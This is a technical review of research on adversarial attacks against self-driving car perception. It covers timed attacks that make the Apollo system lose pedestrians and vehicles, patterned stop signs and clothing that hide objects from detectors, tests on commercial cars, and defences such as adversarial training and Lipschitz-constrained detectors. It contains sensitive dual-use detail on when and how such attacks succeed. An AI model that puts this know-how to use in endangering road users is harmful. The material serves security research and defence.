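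The 2019 study had already shown how much the timing of a fault matters. Jha and colleagues ran 5,000 experiments with random faults in Apollo 3.0 and an NVIDIA driving system, and none caused a safety hazard. A targeted search then found 460 faults that did, concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes, or just under 1%.

How powerful RoboTack appears also depends on the baseline. The paper reports 33 times as much emergency braking as with random attacks, but that baseline comes from the mixed-traffic scenario. Within the same scenarios, choosing when to attack raised emergency braking from 27.0% to 75.2% of runs, less than a threefold increase, and raised crashes about tenfold, from 29 to 299.

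Some of the gap between pedestrians and vehicles may come from the attack software, which had to predict how each attack would change the safety margin. Its predictions were, on average, within 1.5 metres for pedestrians and 5 metres for vehicles. Jha and colleagues found that attacks were less likely to succeed as the prediction error grew, so better predictions for vehicles might have narrowed the gap without any change to Apollo.

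### How long the detector loses each class without an attack

Jha and colleagues measured how long YOLOv3 misses objects in normal driving by running a ten-minute drive through a simulated San Francisco without an attack. They counted how many frames in a row the detector missed each object. For both pedestrians and vehicles, a box with an IoU below 0.6 counted as a miss.

They fitted an exponential distribution to the lengths of these runs of misses. Under this distribution, a run that has lasted ten frames is as likely to end in the next frame as one that has lasted two. With a rate λ and a minimum length of one frame, the average run lasts 1 + 1/λ frames, and 99% of runs are shorter than 1 + ln(100)/λ frames. The table compares these values with the reported 99th percentiles.

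| | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rate λ | 0.717 | 0.327 |
| Average run according to the fit | 2.4 frames | 4.1 frames |
| 99th percentile according to the fit | 7.4 frames | 15.1 frames |
| 99th percentile as reported | 31.0 frames | 59.4 frames |

The detector lost vehicles for longer than pedestrians. The longest 1% of runs of missed detections lasted at least 2 seconds for pedestrians and 4 seconds for vehicles, assuming 15 frames a second. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pedestrians were easier to attack because the camera detector was worse at finding them. The IoU rule can't explain the difference either, because it tends to disadvantage pedestrians, whose boxes are narrow.

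The vehicles may have been harder to detect for other reasons. A car can be visible from much further away than a pedestrian, and parked cars often hide one another. Jha and colleagues don't break the runs down by distance or occlusion, so the figures don't show which class the detector would lose for longer at the same distance.

For both classes, the reported 99th percentile is about four times the value given by the exponential fit. Long runs of misses were evidently much more common than under that fit, probably because misses in consecutive frames aren't independent.

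Jha and colleagues limited the attack's duration so that it could pass for a natural run of misses. If the limits were close to the 99th percentiles, an attack on a vehicle could last almost twice as long as one on a pedestrian. The medians for objects that seemed to leave the lane, 32 and 65 frames, are close to these percentiles, so part of the difference between them may reflect the limits rather than the number of frames needed to mislead Apollo.

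The detector was also imprecise about positions. The standard deviation of the error in a box's centre ranged from 0.41 to 2.01 times the size of the box, depending on the class and direction. A box that is off by 0.41 of its width has an IoU of 0.42 with the correct one. This noise makes it easier to disguise an attack as ordinary error. The detector was a pretrained model running on simulated images. If it was trained on real photographs, the simulator's graphics may account for some of the noise. An attack might be harder to disguise against a detector trained for the car's own cameras.

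### LiDAR range and sensor fusion

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between pedestrians and vehicles mainly to LiDAR. In their simulations, Apollo's LiDAR detector recognised vehicles at distances where it didn't yet register pedestrians. The camera recognised the pedestrians, but because the two sensors disagreed, sensor fusion took longer to add them to Apollo's list of objects. Falsifying the camera image would remove the only evidence of a distant pedestrian, while LiDAR would still detect a vehicle at the same distance.

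Simple geometry makes the difference in range plausible. The number of laser pulses that hit an object is proportional to its visible area and falls with the square of its distance. With the dimensions used earlier, the back of a car has 3.2 times the area of an adult, so an adult receives as many pulses as a car √3.2, or about 1.8, times as far away. If a detector needed the same number of pulses for both and could find a car up to 60 metres away, it could find an adult only up to about 34 metres away. A real detector also uses shape and may need fewer pulses for one class than for the other.

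LiDAR detectors still have this weakness. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a system for predicting when a LiDAR detector will miss an object, lists sparse sensor returns among the conditions in which these detectors miss pedestrians and cyclists.

Independent tests also support the fusion part of the explanation. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ran Apollo's perception software on real recordings from nuScenes and measured how often it detected road users at different distances. Straight ahead, the detection rate fell more slowly with distance for the camera alone than for LiDAR alone or for all sensors combined. Beyond 30 metres, combining the sensors was better than using LiDAR alone but made only partial use of what the camera had detected. One would expect this if fusion held back objects that LiDAR hadn't confirmed. The study didn't separate pedestrians from vehicles,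 however.

Pham and colleagues did separate them, on the same virtual street but with Apollo 7.0, and found that the combined output was much less reliable for pedestrians than for cars. The camera was the weakest sensor overall, but combining it with LiDAR gave much better recall than LiDAR alone and improved precision even more. Their published rates for each class cover only the combined output, so they don't show whether LiDAR caused the difference between pedestrians and cars.

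Late acceptance can be dangerous even if the car eventually detects the pedestrian. According to the planning documentation that Pham and colleagues cite, Apollo plans a path around pedestrians it detects more than 15 metres away. If it detects one on its path at a shorter distance, it stops temporarily. At 45 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it must decelerate at more than 5 metres per second squared to stop within that distance.

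The results for objects that seemed to enter the lane only partly fit the LiDAR explanation. If LiDAR protects vehicles, it should be harder to make Apollo perceive a parked car as moving into its path, because LiDAR still detects the car at the kerb. The attack took twice as many frames for the parked car as for the pedestrian, but it also succeeded more often. The explanation is plausible, but Jha and colleagues didn't test it directly by repeating the attacks with LiDAR switched off, and they don't report the distance at which LiDAR first registered each object.

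### What motion alone predicts

Apollo also approaches the slower car and the crossing pedestrian at different rates. The following idealised estimate uses only speeds and distances from the scenarios and assumes that Apollo perceives both objects equally well.

Apollo normally follows the slower car at a distance of 20 metres. If Apollo drives at 45 km/h and the other car at 25 km/h, Apollo closes the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. The gap then takes 2.9 seconds, or 43 frames, to shrink by 16 metres to 4 metres.

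The pedestrian isn't moving away from the car, so Apollo approaches at its full speed of 45 km/h, or 12.5 metres per second. In 14 frames, it covers about 12 metres. Without an attack, it stops a little over 10 metres from the pedestrian. If it starts braking 14 frames late and brakes no harder than usual, it stops about 12 metres further on, which could be enough to hit them. A delay of only about 7 frames would reduce a 10-metre gap to 4 metres.

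The estimate treats the 4-metre limit as a simple gap and leaves out acceleration and stopping distance. Apollo would have to speed up from 25 km/h before it gained on the other car at the full 20 km/h. If it accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, gaining 16 metres would take about 4 seconds, or 60 frames. But its stopping distance would grow as it sped up, reducing the safety margin, which could therefore fall below 4 metres sooner. Harder braking would help in both situations.

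Even so, the estimate of 43 frames is close to the median of 48 that Jha and colleagues found for a vanishing vehicle. The calculation does not depend on the object's class. Apollo would also need 43 frames to close in on a cyclist riding ahead at 25 km/h, and after 14 frames it would be as close to a car standing across the road as to the pedestrian.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash, which adds up to 14 frames. The match with the headline figure for pedestrians is probably a coincidence because the systems differ, but the result shows that vehicles don't always take 48 frames.

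In another simulation, even shorter gaps in detection led to collisions with vehicles. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a highway simulation in which the car ahead was removed from the LiDAR system's detections. When it was gone for more than 0.4 seconds, or about 6 frames at the rate of RoboTack's cameras, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the system treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal.

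This experiment used simple braking rules rather than Apollo, and 0.4 seconds is the shortest gap in the group, not the average. The emergency brake was supposed to activate when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, yet it activated in 6.1% of the runs without errors, where the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds. This discrepancy is puzzling, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but briefly losing a vehicle can clearly be dangerous when there is little time to react.

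The best evidence that the situation matters comes from Piazzoni and colleagues. They built a statistical model of Apollo's detection errors and used it in simulated drives with Apollo 5.0, the version that RoboTack attacked. The model accounted for an object's position and how much of it was hidden, but not its class, so any difference between the results for pedestrians and vehicles came from the situation.

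Each scenario ran 500 times for each set of sensors. With the camera alone, the car came within 1 metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and within 1 metre of a vehicle driving ahead at about 25 km/h in 61.6%. Apollo detected the pedestrian about as often with the camera as with the other sensors, but large errors in the estimated position kept it from recognising the danger. With LiDAR alone or with all sensors, the car never came that close to the pedestrian or the vehicle ahead.

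So a system that perceives pedestrians and vehicles equally badly can still do much worse in a scenario with a crossing pedestrian. The size of this effect may differ in RoboTack, because the errors a camera makes when it isn't under attack don't resemble those caused by an attacker deliberately making an object disappear.

### How much of the gap comes from detection

Nobody appears to have published a replication of RoboTack or a detailed critique of its comparison between pedestrians and vehicles, so the evidence for separating detection from motion comes mostly from the original results.

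Motion alone could account for nearly all of the 34-frame gap between the pedestrian (14 frames) and the vehicle (48). Making the objects appear to leave the lane instead of vanish took 18 more frames for the pedestrian and 17 more for the vehicle, so the gap barely changed, to 33 frames. This fits a fixed difference between the two situations, although a constant delay in sensor fusion could have the same effect.

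Motion explains less of the difference when objects seem to enter the lane. Both the parked car and the pedestrian end up stationary beside the road, and Apollo approaches the pedestrian more slowly, which should give the attack more time. Yet the median was 24 frames for the pedestrian and 48 for the car. This comparison is the experiment's best sign that perception also matters, whether through LiDAR and fusion or because the camera's track of a pedestrian is easier to move. The different limits on how long the attack could last may also have contributed.

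The camera probably accounts for only a limited part of the 34-frame gap between pedestrians and vehicles. Jha and colleagues report that shifting an object's apparent position generally took 4 to 20 frames, with fewer needed for pedestrians than for vehicles. For the remaining frames, the attack only had to maintain the false position. If this range holds for both classes, the camera accounts for at most about 16 frames of the gap, which is less than half.

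The results give little evidence that the camera detector itself is less robust for pedestrians. Without an attack, it lost vehicles for longer than pedestrians. LiDAR's shorter range for pedestrians may well have added to the gap, but the published figures don't show by how much.

A more direct test would have a pedestrian and a car cross the road on the same path at the same speed, with errors of the same length at the same distance. Any remaining difference in crashes would have to come from how Apollo perceives the two and plans around them. Repeating the runs without LiDAR would show how much of that difference depends on fusion.

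## Whether perturbed objects in the real scene fool a car for long enough

Unlike RoboTack's attacker, someone who can alter only a sign or a shirt must use one fixed pattern as the car approaches. In one set of simulated drives, detectors missed patterned stop signs in up to 71% of frames, but the car never ran one because it had recognised the sign before it needed to brake. With the same method, patterned shirts did lead to collisions with pedestrians. Nobody seems to have published a comparable driving test with perturbed vehicles.

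### The 2017 dispute over distance and angle

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a printed pattern fools a detector only within a small range of distances. A camera has a fixed resolution, so the pattern's fine detail blurs as the camera moves away. The detector may miss a stop sign at one distance but will find it at others, so they expected a majority vote over recent frames to give the right answer.

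In one experiment, researchers printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, an early version of YOLO detected 65% of the plain signs but only 29% of those with one kind of perturbation. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect. But a perturbation designed for a different network became more effective with distance. It lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, probably because its pattern was coarser. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on distance, but greater distance does not always weaken it.

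Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely missed the perturbed signs. In one approach it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. However, they recorded only two frames a second, too few to measure how long an error persisted. If the two mislabelled frames were consecutive, the error may have lasted half a second or more, which is at least 15 frames at 30 frames a second.

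Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, showing that zooming in by just 0.2% made an ordinary perturbed image harmless, but that an image designed for many views at once kept fooling a network at every scale and angle tested. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their images fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture without having to find the object first.

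The dispute continued for a few more months because of that difference. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that signs designed to fool a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. It argued that detectors are harder to fool because they choose their own box around the object, and the box shifts from frame to frame. It also stated that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could fool a detector across distances, angles and lighting.

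In December 2017, three of the four sceptics behind the original argument published some of the missing evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with stop signs whose patterns a person would probably notice. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) filmed altered stop signs outdoors. YOLOv2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames, although they hadn't used that detector to design it.

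These results refuted the claim that no printed pattern could fool a detector from many viewpoints, but they didn't show that a car would run the sign. Eykholt and colleagues tested distances of up to 30 feet, or about 9 metres, and left moving vehicles for later work. A car travelling at 25 mph needs more than 10 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard at 6 metres per second squared, so all their frames come from distances at which a car at that speed could no longer stop in time.

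### Missing the stop sign in many frames and still stopping

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* combined measurements from a real road with a simulated car. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove the simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, deleting detections to match the measured rates. The car had a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's lane-keeping planner, and standard controllers for steering and speed.

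The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs at each speed. No combination made the car run an altered stop sign at any speed at which it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

The car stopped because the patterns failed while it still had room to brake, which takes about 15 metres at 30 mph. YOLOv3 detected one of the patterned signs in only 38% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in 90% between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign before the car was too close to stop.

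The attack success rates also give an exaggerated impression of what the patterns did. Each is an average over the nine distance bands, including bands so far away that the detector missed an unaltered sign too. The same average for the unaltered sign, calculated from the study's detection rates, shows how much the pattern added:

| Detector and attack | Missed, unaltered sign | Missed, patterned sign |
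|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% | 71% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44% | 53% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% | 53% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% | 41% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5% |

The patterns added only about 5 to 15 percentage points to the attack's success rates. About 56 points of the highest rate, 71%, came from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 couldn't find even the unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the patterned sign slightly more often than the plain one.

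The researchers then redesigned the patterns around the distances at which the car still has time to brake. This raised the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign from zero to about 70% on average, ranging from 10% against YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100% against all three detectors at their highest tested speeds. Averaged over the whole approach, the redesigned patterns hid the sign in only 17 to 21 percentage points more frames than the originals, but at the critical distances the success rate rose from 27–34% to 57–85%.

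Higher speeds helped the attack because a faster car has to recognise the sign from further away, and these patterns worked better at long range. Lu and colleagues had expected attacks to be weak at a distance, so that a majority vote would begin with many correct frames. In these tests, the misses came first and the correct detections later, so a vote over many past frames could delay the car's reaction to the sign.

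Even the finding that the original patterns caused no violations depends on how hard the car brakes. When the researchers repeated the YOLOv5 test at 35 mph with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the original pattern still caused no violations. With gentler braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs using tracking settings from Apollo, which starts a track after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses. It ran the sign in 50% of runs using settings from an older version of Autoware, which requires three detections and five misses.

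At the gentler braking rate, a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. YOLOv5 detected even the unaltered sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so the car might sometimes have run the unaltered sign too. The study doesn't report a violation rate for the unaltered sign with these settings.

### Patterned shirts and collisions with pedestrians

The same study tested a pedestrian wearing the adversarial T-shirt designed by Xu, Zhang and colleagues. Unlike the original stop-sign patterns, the original shirt caused crashes. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% after a similar redesign. The finding that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore applies only to stop signs.

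The table shows the collision rates with the original shirt, followed by those with the redesigned one. Each figure is based on ten runs.

| Speed | Braking distance | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

With the original shirt, speed mattered most. YOLOv3 missed the pedestrian in 90% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, 76% at 20 to 25 metres, 32% at 15 to 20 metres and 4% at 10 to 15 metres. At 25 mph, the car could still stop after detecting the pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres, and it never hit the pedestrian. At 35 mph, it had to react while more than 20 metres away, where the detector missed the pedestrian in most frames.

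At 35 mph with YOLOv5, the original patterns caused collisions in 60% of the pedestrian runs and no violations in the stop-sign runs. Between 20 and 25 metres, just before the car had to brake, the detector missed the pedestrian in 37% of frames and the sign in 12%. The higher miss rate would explain the worse outcome for pedestrians, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from the pattern, because it reports no miss rates or collision rates for the same people in plain shirts. For the stop signs, the baseline without a pattern accounted for most of the apparent success, so these results don't show that people are easier to hide than stop signs.

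The simulation also deleted detections independently from frame to frame within each distance band, which understates how often long runs of misses occur. It therefore probably underestimates the danger to a road user the car is already tracking.

For a pedestrian the tracker hasn't started to follow, the error can go the other way. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in 63% of frames and the tracker needs four detections in a row. If the detections are independent, all four frames in a given sequence will contain one only 16% of the time. If they come in long unbroken runs, the figure could be close to 63%, and the car would notice the pedestrian sooner. The collision rates could therefore be too high or too low.

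The simulated car also relied on camera detections alone. The researchers suggest checking these detections against LiDAR but didn't test this. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detectors, and they consider it unclear whether the attacks would work on a real self-driving car.

### Newer patterns for people who move

Clothing patterns have improved considerably since that T-shirt. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed patterns by placing animated pedestrians in digital reconstructions of real streets. Each pattern had to keep working while the pedestrian walked, changed pose and passed behind other objects. When designed with full knowledge of the detector, the patterns hid the pedestrian in 73% of cases on average across three detectors and three driving datasets, compared with 44% for the best of fourteen earlier patterns.

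A pattern designed on YOLOv5 also worked on other detectors. It succeeded in 64% to 82% of cases on ten of eleven conventional detectors, and in 36% on the eleventh, RT-DETR. It was much less effective against four vision-language detectors, succeeding in 19% to 40% of cases. These four differ from YOLOv5 in size, design and training, and the results don't show which difference makes them harder to fool. Even a 19% success rate is too high to ignore if the misses come in one long run.

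The researchers also filmed a person walking in printed clothing. YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. They didn't connect the detector to a tracker or a car, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would have stopped. At a detection rate of 7.5%, a tracker that keeps lost tracks for 30 frames might keep tracking a pedestrian it had already found, but a tracker that needs three detections in a row would rarely pick up a new pedestrian.

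*AdvSerial* comes closer to answering this because it tested trackers, though with cameras mounted above the road rather than on a car. Its clothing pattern was designed to cause long runs of misses. In a simulated junction, the longest run in a video clip was typically about 11 frames with YOLOv2 and reached about 29. The effect on tracking depended heavily on the tracker:

| Tracker | Tracking failures, plain → patterned | Longest loss in frames, plain → patterned |
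|---|---|---|
| Deep SORT | 8% → 57% | 10 → 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8% → 89% | 8 → 47 |
| QDTrack | 15% → 29% | 13 → 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% → 6% | 6 → 8 |

Deep SORT and ByteTrack depend on regular detections, which the pattern stopped. QDTrack compares learned features of objects across frames, which partly made up for the missed detections. The pattern doubled QDTrack's failure rate but didn't lengthen the longest period for which it lost its target. The pattern hardly affected SiamRPN++, which follows a stored image of its target without using a detector. But something else has to select the target first, so SiamRPN++ couldn't detect a new pedestrian by itself.

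The comparison doesn't show that combining frames always protects a system. *AdvSerial* also tested Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that uses information from earlier frames, on images from nuScenes. The attack raised its miss rate from 36% to 66%. Average precision fell much less, from 60% to 52%.

In filmed tests of *AdvSerial*, movement made people easier to detect. YOLOv5 found someone in the patterned clothing in 9% of frames when they stood still and 36% when they walked. Swinging arms and legs hide parts of the pattern and expose parts of the body it doesn't cover. This is mildly reassuring for a pedestrian crossing the road, but 36% is far below the 100% the detector achieved with ordinary clothes.

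Light and weather also affected the miss rate. In simulated images, the pattern designed on YOLOv2 raised it from 6% to 42% on a sunny day and from 31% to 79% on a clear night. Darkness accounted for much of the night-time figure, but the pattern also added more misses at night (49 percentage points) than by day (36).

### Using pedestrians to make a car stop

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried instead to make a car see a stop sign that wasn't there, using patterned shirts worn by pedestrians beside the road. They had no access to the driving system's internals and designed the pattern on a different model. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, at a junction from which they had removed the real sign.

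A single pedestrian with the pattern never made the car stop in ten runs, whether standing or walking. Two pedestrians standing still didn't either. When two walked along with the car, which kept the pattern in view for longer, it stopped in five of ten runs.

The control runs make this result less impressive. The pattern was hidden in a picture of a red flower. When the two walking pedestrians wore the flower without the pattern, the car stopped in three of ten runs, and with ordinary shirts it stopped in one. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the pattern and three with the plain flower could easily be chance, and even the difference between five and one isn't statistically significant (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.14). On the model used to design it, the pattern had a success rate of 33%, compared with less than 1% for the plain flower, but the runs give little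 sign that this advantage carried over to the simulated car.

The choice of driving system also limits the result. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried 27 systems and used the only one that consistently stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none. That system uses a language model to interpret the camera image, and it sometimes reported stop signs at the junction when there were no signs or pedestrians there. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an error has to last before it changes the car's behaviour more strongly than the claim that patterned clothing can reliably stop traffic.

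They also describe an earlier simulated attack in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes was meant to make the car speed up and hit the pedestrian. They consider its setting unrealistic because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

### The missing test for vehicles

No published driving test seems to compare a patterned pedestrian with a patterned vehicle in the same situation. The shirt experiment tested only pedestrians and stop signs, and the newer studies tested only people. PADetBench found larger detection losses for painted vehicles than for people in patterned clothes, but its images don't show whether those losses would last long enough to cause a crash.

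The closest result for an object other than a pedestrian comes from *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which describes a traffic cone whose shape was altered to hide it from both sensors. The researchers placed the cone in the lane of a simulated car running Apollo, and the car hit it in all 100 runs, even though the car's path varied slightly from run to run. This shows that an altered object can stay hidden for long enough to cause a collision, even from a system that combines camera and LiDAR.

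The attack on a cone doesn't show that the same would work on a car. A cone is much smaller, so it covers fewer pixels and reflects fewer laser pulses, and an attacker can change its whole shape. Repainting a car changes how it looks to the camera but leaves the shape that LiDAR detects much the same. A painted car might therefore be easier to hide from the camera than a person in a patterned shirt, but harder to hide from the driving system as a whole.

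### Commercial cars

Most tests on production cars have involved signs and road markings. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which markings on the road led a Tesla on Autopilot to follow a false lane into oncoming traffic. This attack fooled lane detection, so it is weak evidence of whether the car would fail to detect a road user.

The largest test of hiding attacks, described by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used four car models from best-selling US brands. The researchers tried published attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs. They didn't know what software the cars used, so they designed the patterns on publicly available detectors. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, detector and car, and the attack succeeded every time in two of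 them and had no effect in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that these cars store the type and position of each sign they recognise until they have driven past it, whereas an ordinary tracker usually drops a lost object within three seconds. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a pattern meant to make the car detect a false sign only has to work once.

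Suppose a car has five independent chances to recognise a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. An attack that hides a sign must succeed all five times, so it works in 3% of approaches, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once, so it works in 97%. Real chances aren't independent, but Wang and colleagues also found that the car's memory of signs greatly reduced the success of hiding attacks. Some succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measures but no more than 6.6% of the time when the measure included this memory, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

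These results are encouraging for signs, but they probably don't carry over to pedestrians. A car can store a sign's position because the sign stays there, whereas a pedestrian seen two seconds ago may have since stepped into the road. Driving systems also have to cope with undetected signs even without an attack because, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out, signs blow over in the wind and some junctions that should have a stop sign don't have one. A car that misses a stop sign may still avoid a crash by reacting to the traffic at the junction, but if it misses a pedestrian in its path, there may be nothing else in the scene to make it brake.

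By the same reasoning, a car could store the position of a parked vehicle, much as it does for a sign. But it needs new detections to track a vehicle that is braking or changing lanes, just as it does for a pedestrian.

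## Making the detector itself more robust, class by class

Training a detector on attacked images makes it much harder to fool, but usually less accurate on ordinary ones. Published results for such training tend to be a single average over all classes, so it is unclear whether pedestrians benefit as much as cars. Some defences against patches come with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers few small objects.

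### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the detector perturbed images together with the correct boxes. It looks for the network settings θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation the cap allows:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Training has to keep recomputing the perturbations, because those that fooled an earlier version of the network may not fool the current one.

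For a detector such as YOLO, the loss L is the sum of the three parts described earlier, for class, position and objectness (whether a box contains an object). The pixel changes that most increase one part may barely affect another, or even reduce it.

Zhang and Wang, who described their 2019 work as an initial attempt to make detectors robust, used only the class and position losses. For each training image, they computed one perturbation from each loss and kept the one that raised the total loss more. They tested the method with the detector SSD on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The table gives SSD's mAP in percent, with ε = 8 for the attacks.

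| Trained on | Clean images | Class attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Class attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Position attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| The stronger of the class and position attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on attacks against the sum of the class and position losses gave the worst accuracy on clean images and the least protection against class attacks, which Zhang and Wang attribute to conflicts between the two losses. Oddly, training on class attacks protected better against position attacks than training on position attacks did, and vice versa.

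The best method raised the detector's score by 27.6 points under the class attack but lowered it by 24.1 points on clean images. It would therefore improve the average score only if more than about 47% of all images were under attack, and a real car would meet attacks far less often than that. The average doesn't account for an attacker who might choose the most dangerous moments, but a defence that makes the detector this much worse in ordinary traffic would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

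The pattern was similar on COCO, where training raised SSD's mAP under one attack from 2.8 to 16.5 but lowered it on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8. Zhang and Wang report that the remaining failures include images with small objects, which suggests that distant pedestrians may still be vulnerable.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, added the objectness loss and moved the tests to driving data. On KITTI, YOLOv4 had a clean mAP of 80.1. With ε = 4, attacking the class loss lowered it by 2.6 points, attacking the position loss by 4.1, and attacking the objectness loss by 51.7. A defence that ignores objectness therefore leaves out the most damaging of the three attacks.

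Under that attack, the ordinary detector scored 28.4. Training with Zhang and Wang's method raised this to 36.1, and training on objectness attacks alone raised it to 49.4. Training on the strongest of all three attacks for each image gave only 42.3. But on a set of COCO images with eight traffic-related classes, using the strongest attack did slightly better than using objectness alone (34.8 against 33.3). Choi and Tian suggest that the class and position losses conflict more on KITTI, so that training against either can weaken the defence against the other.

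The 21-point gain on KITTI could come from fewer false boxes rather than fewer missed pedestrians. In Choi and Tian's examples, the objectness attack produced many false boxes, and a detector can gain mAP by producing fewer of them. They also don't report how accurate the trained detectors were on clean images.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A newer approach builds robustness into the network. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, redesigned SSD so that small changes to the image can cause only small changes in its class scores. For a network with this property, there is a number c, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

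|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ c ‖δ‖₂

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An attack then can't push a score s below the threshold τ unless ‖δ‖₂ is at least (s − τ)/c. This resembles the earlier margin formula, except that c limits the slope for every possible image, while the gradient describes it at only one.

Lébé and colleagues control c by preventing each layer from amplifying differences between inputs, except for one pooling layer that can amplify them by a fixed factor. They leave the part that positions the boxes unrestricted, so the design doesn't guarantee correct detections. They also built a looser variant, SLipSSD, which gives up some robustness for accuracy. The table shows mAP on KITTI for models trained without adversarial training, under an attack meant to make objects vanish. The budget is the largest ‖δ‖₂ allowed, with pixel values scaled from 0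 to 1.

| Detector | Clean images | Hiding attack, budget 1 | Hiding attack, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

These trade-offs are much better than those of adversarial training in 2019. SLipSSD lost no accuracy on clean images, and LipSSD lost 3 points. Training takes about twice as long, but the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one.

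However, the perturbations were weak compared with those in the earlier tests. The images had 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so changing every value by 8 out of 255 would give a ‖δ‖₂ of about 56. A budget of 1 allows an average change of only about 0.14 out of 255 if the attacker spreads it over the whole image.

An attacker can instead concentrate the ‖δ‖₂ budget on one object, which favours attacks on pedestrians because their boxes are smaller. A budget of 1 is enough to change every value by 2.3 in a pedestrian's box of 40 × 100 pixels, but only by 1.3 in a car's box of 120 × 100, so the pedestrian's pixels can change 1.7 times as much. If each pixel has its own cap, the attacker can make three times as much total change to the car. The choice of cap could therefore affect which class looks more robust.

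The approach also worked less well on more varied images. On PASCAL VOC, clean mAP was 78.7 for SSD, 65.1 for SLipSSD and 56.6 for LipSSD. When Lébé and colleagues trained SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's method, it was slightly less robust than an adversarially trained SSD to the two attacks used in training, but more robust to the other four. Under one of those four, SLipSSD scored 53.7 and the adversarially trained SSD scored 38.4.

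The drop in accuracy seen with adversarial training in 2019 may have come partly from details of the training. Lébé and colleagues followed the original procedure, but with a cap on ‖δ‖₂, and reached a clean mAP of 46.6. With a different optimiser and without batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, they reached 64.1. This version was also more robust to all six attacks.

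### How an average can hide a loss for pedestrians

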